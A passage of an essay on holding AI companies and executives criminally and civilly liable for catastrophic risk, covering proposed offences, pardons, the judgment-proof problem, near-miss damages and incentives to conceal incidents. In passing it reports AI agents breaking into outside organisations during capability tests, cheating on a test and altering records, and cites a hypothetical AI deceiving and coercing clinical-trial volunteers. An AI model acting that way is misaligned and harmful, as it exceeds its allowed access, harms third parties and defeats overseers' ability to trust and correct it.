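Slabe's proposed offence is modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. Under the British law, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures. Slabe replaces the fraudster with an AI system, and prosecutors would not need to show that the system knew or intended anything. Deployment includes internal use, so the offence would cover tests. The company would escape conviction if it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. This puts the burden of proving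 the defence on the company, which has the evidence. OpenAI would have had to explain in court how its agents reached the internet and why nobody noticed for days.

Whether that trial would have happened depends on the harm threshold, which Slabe leaves open. Access to five datasets might not meet it. A threshold low enough to catch near misses would also bring many ordinary software failures into criminal court. The offence he proposes doesn't threaten executives with prison. He argues that a conviction would harm the careers and reputations of the people behind the company, but the survey of managers described earlier suggests that threatening them personally works better.

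The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Slabe discusses, would change the existing doctrine so that an AI's conduct counts as a company's, much as an employee's does, if the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the guilty mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. Hundreds of agents attacking for days and then altering the records looks like such a pattern, though it is less clear that OpenAI benefited from agents that were cheating on its own test. Slabe's main objection is that the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. The rule would still give companies some reason to take care, because careful companies would have fewer accidents to answer for.

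An endangerment offence would punish the failure to take a required precaution. For example, a legislature could make it a crime to test an AI system's hacking skills with reduced safeguards unless an outside inspector had confirmed that the test environment was sealed. A company that skipped the inspection would commit the crime as soon as it began the test, whether or not anything escaped. The law would not have to mention extinction, and prosecutors would not have to explain how the test could lead to it. Such rules would be hard to keep up to date, because a rule about AI containment may be obsolete in a year, whereas mine safety standards could stay in place for decades.

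In 2017, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a new international crime called postericide. A person would commit it by engaging in conduct fit to cause the extinction or near extinction of humanity, if they intended that result or knew the conduct was fit to cause it. The crime would not require any deaths, which is essential because no court would survive to try a completed offence. Including recklessness would also make it much broader than most existing ICC crimes.

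McKinnon was thinking mainly of climate change, where no single company's emissions could wipe out humanity. Her idea fits AI better in one respect, because a single developer's system might conceivably do so. But "fit to cause extinction" raises the same problem of proof as reckless endangerment. The ICC is also poorly placed to enforce such a crime, because an amendment adding a new crime binds only the member states that accept it, and neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers are, is a member.

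### What legislators have put forward

Uthmeier himself has proposed criminal penalties for companies. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* says a company could be liable if it owns, controls or supplies an AI product that takes part in a crime, or if it has "practical control" over the product's design, training or safety settings. It could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor or suspension of its business in Florida. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March unless they hold a special session.

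Bills that threaten individuals with prison are rarer, and they concern other dangers. A Tennessee bill, as introduced for the 2026 session, would make it a felony with a minimum of 15 years in prison to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or murder, or to form an emotional relationship with a user. The bill is specific about the conduct, but the threat of so long a sentence for training a friendly chatbot is hard to take seriously. In 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for violations. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, would have required developers to certify their safety compliance under penalty of perjury. This would have punished lying about precautions, which is far easier to prove than recklessness about the risk of extinction. The bill's sponsor removed the provision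 in August 2024 after the industry objected, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway.

### The campaign to make executives answer personally

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, published in September, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that executives who know AI is dangerous and press ahead without safeguards should expect prison, as drunk drivers do. He sets extinction aside as far too unlikely and asks readers to imagine an AI that hacks a city's traffic lights, falsifies a drug trial or scrambles a bank's records. He thinks existing laws cover such harms.

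Baker's drunk-driving analogy is better than the legal claim. Drunk-driving laws apply even to drivers who harm no one, but all three of Baker's imagined prosecutions come after a disaster. Without a new endangerment offence, an executive who took the same risks without causing a disaster would not face prosecution. Existing law may well cover the traffic case if people die and the company had ignored warnings. It is less likely to cover the bank case, where there might be no deaths and no intent.

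Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) calls for penalties for leaders who release a system despite knowing of serious risks, underfund their safety teams or hide problems from regulators. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He recalls that personal responsibility for his products kept him awake at night and made him look for risks that were not on any checklist.

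This account rests on Tsetis's memory alone, and it makes him look good. It is still interesting because supplements fall under the same federal food and drug law that prosecutors used against John Park over rats. Prosecutors rarely use that law against executives, yet Tsetis says he felt threatened by it. He has also invested in two of the companies he wants to expose to more risk, so his argument is more credible than a competitor's would be.

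Some campaigners go further. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would add safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever a system they created broke the law. Perhaps they would, but they could then be prosecuted even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a careful company weakens the condemnation a conviction expresses and discourages work that society wants.

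The threat of prosecution puts safety testing most at risk. The break-ins happened while companies were measuring how dangerous their models were, and Anthropic found its three intrusions because it looked for them. A company that feared criminal charges might run fewer such tests or avoid searching its old records. Slabe's defence would reduce this problem by rewarding companies that test carefully, but only if courts could be trusted to recognise careful testing.

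Nobody has yet said in much detail what counts as careful AI development. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office announced its proposal without releasing the full legislative language. An executive could not tell from the outline which safeguards would protect a company from prosecution. A phrase like "reasonable precautions" is less vague when an industry has had decades to settle what is reasonable. For AI agents, the first few trials would have to settle it, and the defendants would learn the standard only after being charged.

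Vague laws also give prosecutors more discretion. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's complaint that the state appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The complaint is partly fair, because competitors' models also broke into other organisations, but the attack on Hugging Face was much larger than the intrusions Anthropic first reported. Baker, who wants prosecutions, would rather rely on the states than the federal government, because he expects that after a major incident the Justice Department would bring a case mainly to extract a payoff for dropping it. But most state attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular AI company can win them votes. An executive who thinks prosecution depends on politics may decide that cultivating the right officials protects him better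 than improving his safeguards.

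## Which conditions for deterrence hold for AI developers

The prospect of prosecution would make AI developers more careful about catastrophic risk if six things were true:

1. Prosecutors can identify the people responsible.
2. Those people know what the law forbids.
3. They expect a working court to reach them.
4. The penalty outweighs what they gain from carelessness.
5. They can slow down without a rival taking their place.
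6. They respond by taking more care, not by hiding problems.

The premises don't have to be perfectly true, since a threat that influences some executives is still useful. But if the last premise is badly wrong, the threat does harm.

### Known people, unclear rules

The heads of the leading AI companies are public figures who announce their own decisions. Most experts would also blame their companies first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents gave the developers of general-purpose AI primary responsibility for dealing with its risks.

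Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. In a civil case, the victims can often sue all three and leave them to divide the damages, but a prosecutor has to prove each executive's guilt. Developers may also blame their users. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the defence that a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards breaks the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated attacks, because otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

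A statute can largely settle in advance who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, covers companies that train very large models and anyone who controls such a company through day-to-day authority over development or release. It exempts passive investors and board members without that authority. The bill creates only civil liability, but a criminal law could use the same definition.

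The second premise is much weaker. Every general knows that massacres are illegal, but the law doesn't yet specify how much care an AI developer must take. Ball (2025) objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that under negligence law, judges and juries would set the standard during a lawsuit. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains a different problem, which is that a victim suing for negligence has to name a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding, not whether his trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether an AI company should have built its system at all.

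Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more hopeful because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one. By the same reasoning, a company that ignores a voluntary safety standard for AI may already be taking a legal risk. This helps with precautions that someone has written down, but does little about dangers for which nobody yet knows a reliable precaution, including the most serious ones.

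### Working courts, and a president who pardons

Police in California can arrest the head of an AI company without asking a foreign government for help, a power no international prosecutor has had over a leader in office.

President Trump says his administration has already used the threat of jail against an AI executive. *Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive* (Yildirim, 2026) reports a television interview in which Trump described warning the leader of "one of the big" AI companies. According to Trump, officials asked the man whether he liked the colour orange and told him he was going to jail the next morning, and the executive then "totally changed everything".

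If this happened, it is the most direct evidence that fear of jail can change an AI executive's conduct. The threat was personal and immediate, and it came from people who could carry it out. But Trump did not name the executive or describe what he had done, and he told the story to persuade viewers that they could trust him to control the industry. Even if the story is true, the executive may have done what the president wanted without making anything safer.

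The same president can also remove the threat by pardoning offenders. House Judiciary Democrats (2026), who are his political opponents, estimate that his pardons have cost victims nearly $1.7 billion in restitution and fines. The pardons are a matter of record. *Trump pardons 11, including defendants convicted of Clean Air Act violations* (Williams, 2026) reports that on a single day in July he pardoned nine people convicted in pollution cases. *Trump Erases Corporate Convictions With Unprecedented Pardons* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that he has pardoned corporations too. The pollution cases are the most relevant to AI developers, because a law on AI safety would probably create similar regulatory offences.

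If an executive sees a 30 percent chance of a federal conviction and an even chance of a pardon afterwards, his risk of serving the sentence is 15 percent. A pardon also protects him better than a friendly government protects an indicted leader, because it remains valid after the president who granted it leaves office.

Presidents cannot pardon state crimes, so a state prosecutor's threat may be more credible, provided that states remain free to legislate. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responded to federal proposals to limit that freedom with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Companies also seek protection through state law. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company would lose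 the protection if it had acted intentionally or recklessly, or had not published safety reports.

OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that it takes the threat of lawsuits seriously, since a company has little reason to seek protection from lawsuits it doesn't fear. The bill would still leave a reckless company open to lawsuits. On balance, AI executives have good reason to believe that courts have the power to hold them accountable, but less reason to expect courts to use it.

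### Investors, employees and customers

AI companies also depend on people who can leave. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), an AI startup's main assets are its algorithms and staff. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so engineers there can leave for a rival. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. A criminal charge for endangering the public could therefore drive away a company's engineers and investors long before a verdict.

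Employees may protect an executive as readily as they discipline him. In the best-known case, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned, and Altman returned. Investors in a startup that loses money mostly want fast growth, and if growth stalls, the owners may have to sell the company or close it.

Customers punish frequent failures, such as a chatbot inventing a company's refund policy. They can't easily see a small chance of catastrophe, so a company gains few customers by reducing it. After a disaster, customers may turn against careful companies too, as they did in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Trout points out that this shared reputation lets a careless company benefit from its competitors' precautions.

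### What the penalty competes with

An AI company that delays a model by six months might lose its lead, a much bigger sacrifice than a factory owner makes by holding fire drills. Trout thinks Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This conclusion surprised Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, because he had earlier treated the inability to pay as the industry's main problem.

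Developers can take some precautions without giving up their lead. Checking that a test environment is sealed might take a few days, so a fairly small threat of prosecution could be enough to make an executive order the check. It would take a much larger threat to persuade the executive to postpone a model for months, and a still larger one to persuade them never to build it.

Executives' beliefs may be a bigger obstacle to deterrence than their greed. An executive who sincerely thinks his system is safe doesn't expect the disaster that a court would punish him for. This belief is probably common among people who run AI companies, because those who thought the work too dangerous are less likely to have started one.

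Other executives accept that the danger is real but think they must build the technology because someone worse would otherwise build it first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. A person who believes that his own success lowers that chance may be willing to go to prison for it. He resembles a leader who believes that only a massacre can save his people, although the executive's motives may be far better and his belief may even be true.

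An AI developer who wants to guide the technology has something to lose from prosecution, since he cannot guide it from prison. A ban on running an AI company might frighten him more than a fine.

### When the harm is too large to punish

A wrongdoer is judgment-proof when the harm he causes exceeds anything he could pay or suffer for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. An electric company with $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

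In Shavell's model, society does best when a company chooses the level of care x that minimises

x + p(x) × L

where x is the cost of the care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. A company with assets y, smaller than L, and strictly liable for any accident, instead minimises roughly x + p(x) × y. It therefore takes too little care, and the less it owns, the less care it takes.

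Suppose a company has $100 billion and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. A precaution costing $1.5 billion would cut the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution would save society $100 billion on average, so the company should take it. Under strict liability, where the company pays for any accident however careful it was, it expects to pay $2 billion without the precaution, because it can't pay more than the $100 billion it has. With the precaution, it spends $1.5 billion and still expects to pay $1 billion, so it does better to skip it.

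Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, the company owes nothing if it complies. It therefore takes the precaution, which costs $1.5 billion, rather than face an expected liability of $2 billion. Shavell shows more generally that negligence gives stronger incentives than strict liability to people who can't pay in full. But a company with only $50 billion would skip the precaution under either rule.

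The result is in tension with Weil's argument for strict liability, which is that nobody can yet specify the right precautions. Both the result and the argument seem correct. A negligence rule works better where experts know what care requires, and may hardly work at all where they don't.

Trout thought in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment but that many startups could not. The largest startups have grown much richer since, but no company could pay for an AI disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate cited by Friedman (2025) in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Insurance wouldn't cover the rest, because policies, as Weil understands it, tend to stop at around $10 billion.

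Prison only partly avoids this problem, because courts in most countries can impose nothing harsher than a life sentence, whether the defendant killed a hundred people or a hundred million.

A catastrophe might also leave no court to impose a penalty. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, shows that a cap on what a wrongdoer pays affects incentives differently from a chance that he escapes liability altogether. The worst AI disasters would involve both. The invented figures below show how the threat of a penalty could shrink as the harm grows.

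| Outcome | Chance of conviction afterwards | Sentence | Expected sentence if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people die | 20% | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1 million people die | 20% | 20 years | 4 years |
| Governments collapse | 1% | 20 years | about 10 weeks |
| Everyone dies | 0% | None | None |

The second disaster kills 10,000 times as many people as the first but only doubles the expected sentence, and for even deadlier disasters the threat of punishment falls towards zero.

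An executive who causes human extinction also dies, which is a worse penalty than any court could impose. If he expects to live another 40 years, a decision that raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point shortens his life by nearly five months on average. If he would still take that risk, he either doesn't believe in the danger or thinks the gain is worth it, and a remote chance of prison is unlikely to change his mind.

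### Punishing the harm or punishing the risk

This example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. An executive's carelessness raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 2 percent. If the catastrophe happens, he faces a 20 percent chance of conviction and 20 years in prison. The extra expected penalty for being careless is

0.01 × 0.20 × 20 years = 0.04 years

or about 15 days. Now suppose that the law punishes the careless conduct itself, with a 30 percent chance of a two-year sentence:

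0.30 × 2 years = 0.6 years

or about seven months. The second threat is 15 times as large, although the sentence is only a tenth as long.

The first calculation assumes that a careful executive would be just as likely to go to prison after a catastrophe as a careless one. If care were a complete defence, carelessness would add 2 percent of four years, or 29 days, to his expected prison time. That is twice the first result, but still far below seven months.

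The gap widens if the executive is optimistic. Suppose he thinks his carelessness raises the risk only from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The expected punishment after a catastrophe then falls from 15 days to about three and a half hours. The expected punishment for the conduct stays at seven months, because it doesn't depend on his beliefs about the danger. This is the best argument for punishing risky conduct itself, because many AI developers may sincerely think their work is safe.

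The weak point is the assumed 30 percent chance of prison for careless conduct. If the chance were only 2 percent, the two threats would be equal, and enforcement of corporate safety laws is often that weak. If the AI executive faced a 30 percent chance of conviction but judges were as lenient as South Korea's, who recently imprisoned one in 39 convicted executives and managers, his expected time in prison would be under six days. A conviction without prison would still hurt him, but if nobody enforced the endangerment offence, it would be little better than a murder charge that no one would survive to bring.

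### Rivals who don't slow down

Even a frightened executive may think slowing down would achieve nothing. Friedman quotes Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it was "happening whether I do it or not". He then decided to take part. His reasoning may be partly an excuse, but the incentive he describes is real.

In this invented example, each of two companies can be careful or careless. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's.

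| | B is careful | B is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| A is careless | 15, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each company earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 10. If the law imposes an expected penalty of 6 on any careless company, carelessness earns a company only 9 when its rival is careful and −1 when its rival is careless. Both companies then prefer to be careful, and each earns 10.

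If the law penalises only one of two competing companies, that company becomes careful, while the other stays careless and takes most of the market. Selective prosecution can therefore shift the work to whichever company the prosecutor ignores. This is a good reason to prefer an industry-wide rule over a single famous trial.

American law can't bind the whole industry, because some of it is in China. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* sets out the common objection that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger would come from Chinese models instead. This is a strong objection to a long pause but a weak one to precautions that take little time or money, since no American company will lose to China because it checked its test environment properly. Having fewer companies take a risk also has some value, even if others continue.

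Tribunals also face a version of this problem, because a president can replace a general who refuses to order a massacre. But the general's successor has to fear the same court, whereas a Chinese executive has little reason to fear a prosecutor in California.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Nobody can sue after extinction, so Weil wants companies to pay for the risk earlier. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* summarizes the proposal, which he calls pulling liability forward. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

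His example is an AI that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A few hundred fall ill and sue. The company pays for their injuries. It also pays further damages because it released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and it could not have been sure the failure would be so limited.

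Suppose, to use Weil's figures, that the system had one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. With eight billion people alive, those risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, a figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion, without counting future generations. If the company was certain to face one such lawsuit, damages of $81 billion would make it bear the full risk. If the chance of a lawsuit was only one in ten, the damages would have to be $810 billion. (Weil's formula has other parts, which this leaves out.)

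Near-miss damages are meant to solve the judgment-proof problem, but for serious risks these sums may themselves exceed what a company can pay. The threat of losing everything could still make companies much more careful than they are now, but it wouldn't make them take the full harm of a catastrophe into account.

The law is also far from allowing such awards. American courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, the Constitution limits their size, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil doubts that judges will make the necessary changes, so he looks to legislatures. He is less worried that juries will estimate the risks badly, because companies respond to the award they expect, and random errors tend to cancel out.

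Deterrence also requires someone willing to sue. The July attack on Hugging Face looks very much like one of Weil's near misses, but Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing. If victims depend on the industry, attorneys general may have to bring the cases.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also considers requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A company whose founder dismisses the danger would then have to persuade an insurer, who has money at stake and no ambition to build the first superhuman machine. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise it weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the harm. One advantage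 of a criminal penalty is that nobody can buy insurance against going to prison.

### Shared bills and written records

Friedman proposes that if one AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other AI companies would cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. A formula using computing power, model size and revenue would estimate how risky each company is.

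Suppose a disaster costs $500 billion and the company responsible can pay only $100 billion. Its competitors owe the remaining $400 billion, so they have a strong reason to find out beforehand whether it is being careless. They might share safety tools, demand outside audits or form a mutual insurance fund. This directly addresses the race, because each company may have to pay for its rivals' recklessness.

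One objection is that a company might take more risks if others will pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to require the company that caused the harm to spend all its own money first. It would then be no better off than it is today, when the public bears the rest of the loss. A more serious limit is that even the whole industry's wealth is finite. In the comments on his summary, Weil estimates that joint liability would raise the maximum that could be paid less than tenfold. Competitors may also struggle to find out what happens inside each other's laboratories, and the scheme threatens companies rather than the people who run them.

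Documentation duties would make those people easier to hold responsible. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about safety choices is kept inside a laboratory. Its model bill would remove the need for that proof, but only after a disaster, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Written records could help much earlier. Kierans and colleagues want companies to document how they weigh risks against other goals, and why. They take aviation as a model, where software makers must keep records that regulators can audit.

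They also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, which found that the industry formally complied with the rules while practicing "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A duty to record each serious warning, and the reason for accepting the risk, would make warnings harder to overlook. It would also let a prosecutor prove what an executive knew without waiting for a catastrophe. But the recording has to be compulsory, since executives like Blankenship worry about what a memo might prove in court.

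### Teaching companies to hide the warning signs

All these remedies require small failures to become known, but they also give companies a reason to hide those failures. Serbian commanders responded to the tribunal by moving bodies, and AI companies could hide evidence with much less effort.

A company could conceal an incident, settle quietly with the victims or stop running tests that might reveal a problem. It could also fix the visible problem without addressing its cause. In Weil's example, engineers might train the AI not to deceive patients in clinical trials without making it any more honest elsewhere. The next failure might then come without warning. Weil concedes that this could happen. To reduce the danger, he would award large damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That gives companies less reason to make superficial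 fixes, but it does not stop them from concealing incidents.

Suppose a company can fix a flaw at a cost of 10 units or hide it at a cost of 1. A hidden flaw has a 30 percent chance of being discovered, and the penalty is then 20. Hiding costs 7 on average, so the company hides the flaw. If the penalty for hiding rises to 40, hiding costs 13 on average, and the company fixes the flaw instead. But if the company must also pay a penalty of 5 for a flaw it reports and fixes, reporting and fixing it costs 15, and the company goes back to hiding.

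The penalty for a problem should be light if the company reports it promptly and heavy if the company conceals it. Aviation regulators already treat pilots similarly. High staff turnover at AI companies may also help expose concealed problems, since a secret known to hundreds of engineers is hard to keep once some of them work for a competitor.

Leniency for reported problems conflicts with Weil's proposal, which would impose the largest damages for the incidents that reveal a serious danger. The conflict is mild when the victims already know they were harmed, because the company has little to hide, but much sharper when a company finds an incident by searching its own records, as Anthropic did. A workable law would have to make such searches mandatory and greatly reduce the damages for whatever a company finds and reports, even though some careless companies would then pay less than they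 should for the risks they took.
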